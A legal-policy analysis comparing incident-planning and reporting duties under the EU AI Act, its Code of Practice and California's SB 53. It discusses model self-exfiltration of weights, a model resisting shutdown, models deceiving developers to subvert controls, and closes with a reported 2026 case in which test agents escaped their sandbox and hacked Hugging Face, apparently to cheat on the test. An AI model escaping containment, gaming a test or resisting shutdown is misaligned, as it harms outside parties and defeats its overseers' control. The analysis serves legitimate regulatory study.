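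On the first version of the facts, this is a serious incident under Article 3(49). But the provider probably doesn't have to report it under Article 73, because software that diagnoses patients is normally a medical device. It would report to the medical-device authority instead. The medical-device rules also cover some incidents that might have caused serious harm. Article 73 would require a report only if the error infringed fundamental rights, for instance if the software regularly missed clots in women and this amounted to unlawful discrimination.

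Article 73 is more likely to apply in full to software that prioritizes emergency calls, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Suppose such a system ranks a house fire as low priority. The dispatcher follows the ranking, and the fire engine arrives 20 minutes late, after a resident has died and the house has burned down. If the crew would probably have saved her by arriving on time, the provider has to report her death. The destruction of the house could also be a serious incident, even if everybody had escaped.

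### What providers must plan for under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by giving its users technical information. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change the text of Article 9.

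Unlike SB 53, Article 9 sets no minimum amount of harm, so providers must consider harms to people that are too minor to report. The provider of the dispatch software, for example, would have to consider delays that might leave somebody with a mild cough, although it would never have to report the cough. California's reporting duty, by contrast, covers less severe harm to people than its planning duty does. A developer there plans for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries but may have to report a single minor injury.

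The EU's reporting duty, however, covers more kinds of harm than Article 9, which doesn't name property, the environment or infrastructure. The provider of the dispatch software therefore has to plan for the resident's death but perhaps not for the loss of her house.

| Harm | Planning under Article 9 | Reporting under Articles 3(49) and 73, before exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Any foreseeable risk to health or safety | Death or serious harm to one person |
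| Infringement of fundamental rights | Any foreseeable risk | Any infringement in the Act's wording; only large-scale ones in the Commission's draft |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Only through its effects on health, safety or rights | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Damage to property | Not named | Serious harm |
| Damage to the environment | Not named | Serious harm |

Property and infrastructure do appear elsewhere on the planning side, in the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A component can count as a safety component because its failure would endanger "the health and safety of persons or property", and critical infrastructure is one of the Act's listed areas of use. These rules determine who has to comply with Article 9, but they don't add to the harms it covers. A company might have to comply partly because a failure of its software could destroy property,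 even though Article 9 only requires it to manage risks to people.

Article 9 probably does not cover harm to property or the environment. Article 3(49) lists both separately from fundamental rights, which would be largely unnecessary if those rights already covered them. The preamble to the Omnibus also describes the Act as protecting "health safety and fundamental rights", without mentioning property. A broader reading is still possible. "Safety" could include the safety of property, as it seems to in the definition of a safety component, and "fundamental rights" could cover some of these harms, since the Charter protects the right to property and includes a principle of environmental protection. A careful provider would therefore consider damage to property as well.

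The gap is smaller once an incident has happened, because Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident, assess its risks and take corrective action, whichever of the four harms it caused. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate "other risks" that emerge from monitoring a system after its sale, which could include the risk of burned houses. But Article 9 requires measures only against identified risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

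### Does Article 73 have any effect yet?

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it has probably had no practical effect. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed Article 9 and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, until at least December 2, 2027.

An authority could argue that the legislature kept the date because it wanted reports to begin. The Act's list of high-risk uses is already public, so a company that sells recruitment software can easily see that the list includes its product. But the list makes a system high-risk only through Article 6, which does not yet apply. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also still a draft in summer 2026, with comments open until June 23, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines*.

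Article 111(2), which exempts most systems already on the market, is an even greater obstacle to that argument. The exemption covers Article 73 but not the practices prohibited by Article 5. Even if an authority could show that a recruitment tool on sale today is high-risk, the provider could answer that, as the operator of an exempt system, it is not yet subject to Article 73.

This exemption will outlast the postponement. Suppose one company starts selling a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027, and a competitor starts selling a nearly identical tool in January 2028. If both tools are found in 2030 to have unlawfully rejected thousands of women, the competitor would have to report it, but the first company would not unless it had significantly changed its tool's design. Providers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design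 stays the same.

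## How do planning and reporting differ for the EU's most capable general-purpose models?

Article 73 may have no practical effect yet, but Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

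Article 55(1) contains both a planning duty and a reporting duty. As given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from developing a model, putting it on the market or using it. Providers must also test the model, partly by attacking it to find its weaknesses, and protect it against cyberattacks. Under the reporting duty, they must send the AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay.

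The planning duty depends on the term "systemic risk" and the reporting duty on "serious incident". A serious incident has the same definition here as for high-risk systems, so it must lead to one of the same four kinds of harm.

### Harm at scale and harm to one person

Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning it can spread through the many companies and users that rely on a model.

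The definition gives no number of deaths or amount of money, but it clearly concerns large effects. Recital 110, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the example of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", whereas a serious incident can affect just one person.

If a chatbot tells someone to take ten times the correct dose of a heart drug and he dies after following the advice, his death could be a serious incident, even though the provider might never have had to plan for that risk. Wrong doses could become a danger to public health if thousands of apps used the same model. But a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Weaker models also get doses wrong, so the provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

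Providers can carry out the planning duty by following the EU's Code of Practice. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask each signatory to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk it identifies. The signatory then decides which risks are acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Providers therefore set part of the planning threshold themselves, whereas they must report events on a fixed list.

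The two duties are connected because a signatory has to investigate each serious incident and use what it learns to reassess systemic risk. The death from the wrong dose would not itself be a systemic risk, but the investigation might find a fault that also affects the model's answers about explosives or pathogens.

### Can a model have a serious incident?

Article 55 binds the provider of a *model*, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. Training produces a model, and a system is a product built around it, with an interface and often tools such as a web browser. One company may provide the model while another builds the system.

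Under a literal reading of the definition, a model's provider would have nothing to report unless an AI system failed. This limits reporting less than it seems to, because a model cannot do anything until somebody runs it in software that feeds it inputs and uses its outputs. Most software that runs a large model would count as an AI system, which the Act defines broadly as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The software that researchers use to test an AI agent would probably count too.

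The theft of a model's weights is harder to fit into the definition. Copying the weights from a server doesn't make an AI system malfunction. The theft could count as an "incident", which is a broad word, but only if it is an incident "of an AI system", and a file in storage is not obviously a system.

The mismatch also makes it less clear who must report when another company's product causes the harm. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on a large model and the app encourages a child to hurt herself, the system belongs to the start-up, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* suggests that the model's provider should report too. Under the recital, the duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", whoever built the system. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot override the law's articles.

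The Code of Practice largely avoids the problem because its test is whether the "involvement" of a provider's model led to the harm. But its glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation, so the Code cannot override the words "AI system" in Article 3(49).

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the matter either, because it expressly leaves out the Article 55 duty. Its proposals, such as the 5% minimum for property damage and the large-scale test for infringements of rights, therefore don't formally apply to providers of general-purpose models. A provider could still cite them because the definition of a serious incident is the same, but the Commission could reply that it wrote them for a different kind of product.

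### Misbehavior in tests before release

A company may see a model's most dangerous behavior before anyone outside has used it. If the model tries to deceive its testers or escape from the test environment but harms nobody, that is not a serious incident under the Act's definition. It is harder to say whether the definition covers a test that causes harm outside the company, such as an unreleased model breaking out of a hacking exercise and permanently destroying a stranger's database.

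Article 3(63) could exempt the company because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 2(8) also leaves such models outside the Act's scope entirely. If an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, it can't be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it.

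Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption goes. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some think the exemption excludes testing from the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that one of the 2026 intrusions, which began in an internal test, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

The first argument for a narrow exemption is that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's "development". The recital on reporting also mentions development. In the Commission's view, a provider must also notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the computing threshold. If the provider claims that the model poses no systemic risk and the Commission disagrees, the obligations apply from when the model met the threshold. A model can meet the threshold during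 training, months before the public can use it.

These arguments are stronger for planning than for reporting. A duty to assess a model's risks would be of little use if it began only on the day of release, because the provider would already have made the decision that the assessment should inform. A duty to report incidents could begin that day and still cover every later incident. However, Recital 115's reference to "development" would have little purpose if providers never had to report incidents from that stage.

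Using a model internally is different from testing it. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own processes, but not models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider can place such a model on the market by building it into a system for its own internal use. The provider must still put the system into service, which the Act defines partly as "own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that uses an unreleased model to write software in its Paris office might meet that condition, but a safety test in California probably would not.

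The exemption also applies only before a model reaches the market, so a company testing a model it already sells in Europe cannot claim the exemption merely because the test is research. The Code treats versions with different tools or fewer safeguards as versions of the same model, so switching off a released model's safeguards for a test should not make it a new, unreleased one. It is less clear how to treat a successor that shares much of the older model's training.

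SB 53 has no similar gap, because it makes no exception for research before release. In Europe, only the Court of Justice can settle the question. A provider whose unreleased model has harmed an outsider would take a considerable risk by relying on the exemption.

### Which events does Commitment 9 cover?

Commitment 9 of the Code sets out how signatories should report serious incidents. It lists these events, with deadlines of between two and 15 days for an initial report:

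- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks";
- a death;
- serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these come from the Act except the cybersecurity breach. The Code defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights or associated assets, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorized person or by the model itself ("self-exfiltration"). So an intruder who opened the storage but copied nothing could meet the definition, even if nobody was injured or lost money. If this reading of the category is right, a signatory must report a theft to the AI Office even when California would not require a report until somebody got hurt.

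But it is uncertain whether a breach counts if it causes none of the four harms in the Act. Commitment 9 applies to "serious incidents", and the Code adopts the Act's definition of that term. The list of events appears in a measure called "Reporting timelines", so a signatory could argue that the list only sets deadlines for incidents that already meet the definition. The signatory would then have to report a death that resulted from a cyberattack sooner than other deaths, but would not have to report a breach that caused none of the four harms. Every report must also describe "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group", which supports this narrow reading.

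The broad reading fits the list better. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact and injures nobody, so theft alone would rarely cause any of the four harms. Exfiltration would be an odd choice for the Code's leading example of a serious breach if most cases did not count. The Code also requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the theft of a dangerous model is plainly relevant to that purpose.

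Some breaches will be reportable on either reading. If a model breaks into a company and copies its customers' personal data, the intrusion may infringe EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The dispute matters most for stolen model weights and for attacks on systems that hold no personal data. The broad reading seems the better interpretation of the Code, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's duty for companies that have not signed the Code.

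As under Article 73, the event must have happened, but the signatory need not have proved its cause. The signatory has to report if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the event, or if the signatory establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. If a hospital permanently loses its records after an attack, and the signatory finds in its logs that the suspected attacker had asked its model to write similar malware a day earlier, it probably has enough to report. If the attacker had never used the malware, the signatory would have nothing to report.

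Under the Code, "involvement" also covers harm that people cause with a model's help, whether or not a human supervised the model. The malware's author may have directed every step, in which case a similar attack could fall outside California's planning definition.

Providers will often learn about incidents from outsiders, because other companies build products on their models and other people use them. The Code therefore requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for these companies and users to report incidents.

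### What a report must contain

The initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, and the model's part in them, with any supporting material. It also describes what the signatory has done or plans to do, and any action it recommends to the authorities. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The signatory can report before it knows everything, but it must record what is missing.

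The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this principle will hold in practice. A provider may well hesitate to describe its failed safeguards to the body that can fine it.

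### Do near misses trigger a report?

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The Code mentions near misses in several places but never requires signatories to report them as incidents.

Most of the references to near misses concern planning. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies its model's systemic risks. If near misses suggest that those risks have become unacceptable, it must reassess its whole framework for managing them. A near miss can also require the signatory to update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The only reference in Commitment 9 requires reports on incidents that did cause harm to include data on related near misses if monitoring has revealed a pattern.

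The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss through a revised risk assessment, because the signatory must send the updated Model Report with a log explaining how and why it changed. If a model almost disabled a power station, an honest signatory would presumably mention it in the log.

Updating the Model Report is slower than filing an incident report and leaves more to the signatory's judgment. A signatory must update it only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. It then has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and must send it to the AI Office soon after approving it internally. A signatory that had already assumed its model might attack a power station could conclude that the near miss did not undermine its case. SB 53's deception category has a similar weakness.

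The uncertainty about cybersecurity breaches also affects whether and when the AI Office learns of a harmless theft of model weights. It should hear within days if the theft is a serious incident, but if the theft is only a near miss, it may hear weeks later in a revised assessment, or not at all.

### Systemic risks that may never become serious incidents

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. All four could cause serious incidents, but some could also occur without causing any of the four harms in Article 3(49). The examples in the table are invented.

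| Risk | What happens | Does it cause one of the Act's four harms? | Does the Code list the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model helps a group make a pathogen, and police destroy it before anyone falls ill | No | No |
| Loss of control | A model blocks its developer's attempts to shut it down for a week but damages nothing | No | No |
| Cyber offence | Criminals use a model to shut down payment systems in six countries for two days, and engineers then restore everything | Probably not | Yes, on the broad reading of "cybersecurity breach" |
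| Harmful manipulation | Chatbots mislead millions of voters with personalized messages before an election | Only if this infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only on the same condition |

Loss of control shows the difference between planning and reporting most clearly. The Code describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so the risk materializes as soon as that happens, even if nobody is harmed. The Code's cybersecurity category for incident reporting would cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, but it might not cover one that stayed on the company's computers and refused to stop.

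Harmful manipulation can affect a whole country and still be hard to report as a serious incident under Article 3(49). Misled voters have suffered no physical harm, and their property is intact. Interference with an election does not qualify merely because it affects democracy. The provider would have to identify a breach of an EU law obligation meant to protect fundamental rights, such as the Act's own ban on certain manipulative techniques.

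The pathogen case is more debatable. One could say that the risk never materialized because police prevented the attack. But the Code counts lowering the barriers to making such weapons as part of the risk, and the model has already done that. A completed attack would almost certainly injure someone and so require a report.

The payment attack causes serious but not irreversible disruption, and the lost sales are not clearly harm to property. Without the Code's cybersecurity category, a provider might not have to report an attack that it had to plan for.

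### Who signed the Code?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. That chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it has no practical effect yet for many of the smaller signatories.

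Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). For any model that meets the definition of systemic risk, Article 55 still requires Meta to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. But Meta can argue that the Code's fixed deadlines don't bind it and that a theft of weights that harms nobody is not a serious incident under the Act.

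Companies that don't sign the Code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. A company that ignored cybersecurity breaches would then have to explain why, so the Code can influence even companies that rejected it. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information than signatories.

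The AI Office can send a legally binding request to any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed. The Office issued its first formal requests on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of which concerned security and the monitoring of models already on the market. It could use the same power to ask about a near miss that no company had to report, if it already had some reason to ask.

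## Why do the planning and reporting lists differ?

Companies in California and the EU must plan for some disasters without having to report the warning signs, and must report some small harms that they don't have to plan for. There are four plausible explanations: planning and reporting serve different purposes, actual harm is easier to prove than increased risk, legislators took the definitions from different older laws, and California's legislators shortened the list of reportable events to address opponents' concerns. Each explains part of the mismatch, but the concessions to opponents best explain California's biggest gap, which is that companies don't have to report a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone.

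### Costly precautions and cheap reports

Planning costs money whether or not the harm happens. A developer that plans seriously for the risk that its model could help terrorists has to test the model, build safeguards and perhaps delay its release. It makes sense for a law to require this only for harms bad enough to justify the expense. A report costs much less, and a company has to write one only after something has gone wrong.

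In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list this low cost among the benefits of incident reporting. They also argue that incident reports can alert regulators to dangers nobody thought to plan for. Governor Newsom commissioned the report after he vetoed SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, drew on the report when he wrote SB 53.

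If these purposes explain the mismatch, the reporting threshold should be lower than the planning threshold, because an authority can learn from one death how the same fault might kill a hundred people. The reporting list should also include harms from unexpected causes.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models fit both predictions. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, but a single death can be a serious incident, however the model caused it. The rules for high-risk systems fit less well, because Article 9 covers even minor risks to health, while Article 73 covers only serious harm to health. This may be because a provider can often deal with a minor risk cheaply, for example by adding a warning to the instructions.

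California's law only partly fits this explanation. For injuries, the reporting threshold is much lower than the planning threshold, but for property damage it is no lower on the stronger reading of the law. The law also limits reports to a few routes to harm, which makes it harder for the state to discover unexpected ones.

The rule on the theft of model weights is the hardest to explain as a way to learn from incidents, because a legislature with that aim would have no reason to wait for an injury before requiring a report.

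One reason to exclude some informative events is that an authority can receive too many reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". They also cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. But that agency deals with companies across many industries. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds in September 2025, and they are unlikely to suffer enough thefts of model weights to overwhelm a state office.

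### An invented example: five years without a report

The choice of trigger can determine whether an authority receives any reports. Suppose that frontier models cause a catastrophe once every 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and that one dangerous event in 50 becomes a catastrophe while the other 49 are near misses. Dangerous events, including near misses, then happen about once a year (0.02 × 50 = 1).

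If the events are independent and happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance that none happens in *t* years is e^(−rt). Over five years, the chance of no catastrophe is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The chance of no dangerous event of either kind is e^(−5), or less than 1%.

| What triggers a report | Events a year | Expected reports in five years | Chance of no report in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
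| Catastrophes only | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Any dangerous event that injures somebody, assuming one in ten does | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| All dangerous events, including near misses | 1 | 5 | 0.7% |

SB 53 lies between the two extremes because a single injury is enough for some of its categories. The middle row roughly shows the effect, but the true figure would depend on how often dangerous events injure people in one of the ways SB 53 lists.

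If only catastrophes had to be reported, the authority would learn almost nothing from five years without a report, because it would probably receive none even if the danger were real. If near misses also had to be reported, five years without a report would be good evidence that dangerous events were rarer than once a year.

This conclusion depends on developers detecting and reporting every event. If they reported every catastrophe but only one near miss in five, the chance of no report would rise from less than 1% to about 34%. Underreporting is a realistic worry, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it.

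The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful. One flaw in a popular model could cause several near misses in the same month, followed by years without any after the developer fixed it. At the same average rate, such clustering makes long gaps between events more likely. The example also leaves out false alarms, which a near-miss trigger would probably produce more often.

### Is actual harm easier to prove?

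An injury is usually easier to prove than an increase in risk. Hospital records can prove an injury, but proving that a model's deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk requires estimating the risk with and without the deception, and experts may disagree about both estimates.

Companies have an interest in triggers they can apply with confidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, reproduces letters from the bill's opponents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, feared investigations based on what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". This objection to the definition of catastrophic risk also applies to any duty to report an increased risk. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained about the incident definition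 itself and asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers".

But the final amendments made two of the triggers harder to prove. The July text required a developer to report any theft of its model weights, which it could often confirm from its own computer logs. The final text requires a report only if the theft is also connected to an injury. The July text also covered a model's deception of its developer, whether or not the deception increased catastrophic risk. In September, the legislature limited this trigger to deception that increases that risk.

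Estimated risks are hard to prove, which is a good reason to require reports of definite events instead. But the theft of model weights is a definite event, so if legislators had mainly wanted triggers that were easy to apply, they would have kept the July wording on weights.

The EU's law doesn't consistently favor harms that are easy to prove either. Deaths and injuries are easier to prove, but a provider may also have to report a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a court can take years to decide whether a recruitment tool discriminated unlawfully.

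### Where the definitions came from

The EU almost certainly adapted the AI Act's definition of a serious incident from its 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation uses the same term and covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A manufacturer normally has 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act sets the same three periods, although it applies the two-day limit to widespread infringements and disrupted infrastructure. The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, in which manufacturers check a product before they sell it and market surveillance authorities deal with dangers that appear later. One injury matters in such a system because all other copies of the product may have the same fault.

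This history explains why one death is enough in the EU, but not why near misses don't count. The medical-device regulation also covers incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included the same words, but legislators chose to narrow the definition, and the final Act covers only incidents that lead to harm.

The history also helps explain the mismatch between the EU's two definitions for general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations and created a new planning term, systemic risk, but reused the incident definition that already existed for high-risk systems. That is probably why Article 55 requires the provider of a *model* to report incidents, while Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*.

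California's planning definition comes from an earlier bill about catastrophes, SB 1047. *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists that bill among SB 53's inspirations, along with the EU AI Act and the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight all reappear in SB 53.

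A high threshold made sense in SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban and mainly requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, yet its threshold for property damage is twice as high. If the cost of precautions alone had determined the threshold, SB 53's lighter requirements should have come with a lower one.

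The casualty threshold doesn't seem to come from a calculation of costs either. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The July bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure came from and said it seemed high. The committee's July amendments lowered it to 50.

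The reason for limiting the list of ways a model can cause a catastrophe is clearer. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. The committee defended each item on SB 53's list as something that used to require expert knowledge. An accident in which a model misjudges a temperature and blows up a chemical plant doesn't fit that description, which may be why California's planning definition omits such accidents.

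California's reporting duty has a different origin. Bommasani and colleagues based their recommendations on adverse event reporting in medicine and public health, where doctors and manufacturers report problems such as possible vaccine side effects, and the reports are collected to look for patterns across many cases. California therefore combined a planning definition about mass casualties with a type of reporting designed for ordinary injuries. California uses the planning term to define one category of reportable event, harm from a catastrophic risk, which is why it is so hard to say whether a $900 million cyberattack is reportable.

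### How SB 53's list of incidents became shorter

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a bill on whistleblowers and public computing into a broad transparency measure. The press release announcing the change, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gave weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of what companies would have to report. Wiener also called the bill "a work in progress".

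The list of incidents changed considerably before the legislature passed the bill in September.

| Event | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or copies model weights without permission | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Same wording, but with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
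| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the danger thresholds in its developer's safety plan for the first time | Reportable under the committee's July amendments | Not on the list |

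The last of these would have connected planning and reporting directly. Developers already had to describe in their safety plans how they would test for dangerous capabilities, and the July amendments required them to set thresholds for those capabilities. If a model reached a developer's threshold for helping to make biological weapons, for example, the developer would have had to tell the state before anyone misused the model.

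In its September analysis, the committee said the bill's author had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That description best fits the new rule for model weights, since the July text already required harm for a loss of control.

The committee's description of the law's purpose stayed the same when the list changed. Both of its analyses say that incident reporting should allow people to identify and reduce potential harms before they become catastrophes. Both also give "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident that developers must report to the police. The final definition probably doesn't cover this unless the weapon hurts somebody. The July trigger for reaching a danger threshold might have covered some of these cases earlier. The committee may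 have copied the example from its first analysis, but legislators who relied on the second could easily have thought the bill covered more than it did.

### Who asked for the change?

The public record does not show who asked for the change. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had spoken with TechNet, a trade group. Neither fact shows that Anthropic or TechNet wanted developers to report thefts of weights only after an injury. Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his staff declined to say who made particular edits.

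The San Francisco Public Press then requested the legislature's records. According to its follow-up article, it received letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, which the Senate Rules Committee withheld under a legal exemption. In the letters in the committee's two analyses, the industry didn't ask for a death-or-injury test. It attacked vague triggers, asked for more time to investigate incidents, and argued that a developer can't be expected to report what happens in products that other companies build with its model.

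The letters do seem to have influenced the planning definition. In July, the trade groups objected that it covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and that it counted a model's mere assistance with a cyberattack. The final definition includes neither. The groups also complained that SB 53 used three overlapping terms for risk, and the legislature later merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The record contains no similar request about the theft of weights, only the result and the committee's general explanation that the bill changed to address opposition.

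The legislature also had a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, which covered any unauthorized access to the weights of any foundation model. A large developer might have had to report an employee who opened a file for an old, harmless model without permission. But the legislature could have solved that problem by requiring reports only when somebody copied or changed the weights of a frontier model. The September amendments limited the reporting duty to frontier models, which made the injury requirement less necessary.

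### Did the California Report recommend a narrow list?

Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with narrow reporting criteria, based on a "tightly defined set of harms". They suggested covering events with material harm to "life, physical property, or financial interests", and counted other unintended or detrimental outcomes as potentially reportable. The July list was closer to these suggestions because it included property damage from a loss of control, although the advice to start with narrow criteria might, on its own, seem to support the September changes.

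At least one of the bill's sponsors thought the July list was already narrow enough. The Secure AI Project, writing with a coalition of other groups, told the committee that the bill followed the recommendation by creating a "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". At the time, that set included the theft of weights even when it caused no injury.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 lets members of the public report to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. But the official channel for public reports uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it isn't designed for someone who discovers a theft that has caused no harm.

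The legislature didn't adopt the advice on what to do after starting with narrow criteria. Bommasani and colleagues wanted agencies to review the reports regularly for new kinds of danger, and suggested letting agencies expand the criteria. SB 53 doesn't let any agency expand its definition of a critical safety incident. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. If developers report very little because the criteria are narrow, these summaries will contain little evidence for widening the criteria.

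The legislature could still widen the list. Bommasani and colleagues point out that California has amended its data-breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. But in November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53.

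## Did the AI intrusions of 2026 have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task with little supervision.) California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident almost certainly don't apply, but evidence that came out after the officials spoke makes the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, a close question. In the EU, the answer mostly depends on whether a cyberattack can be a serious incident under the Code of Practice if it causes none of the four harms in the AI Act.

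### What happened in July

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, but they left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

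The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and say no one was physically injured.

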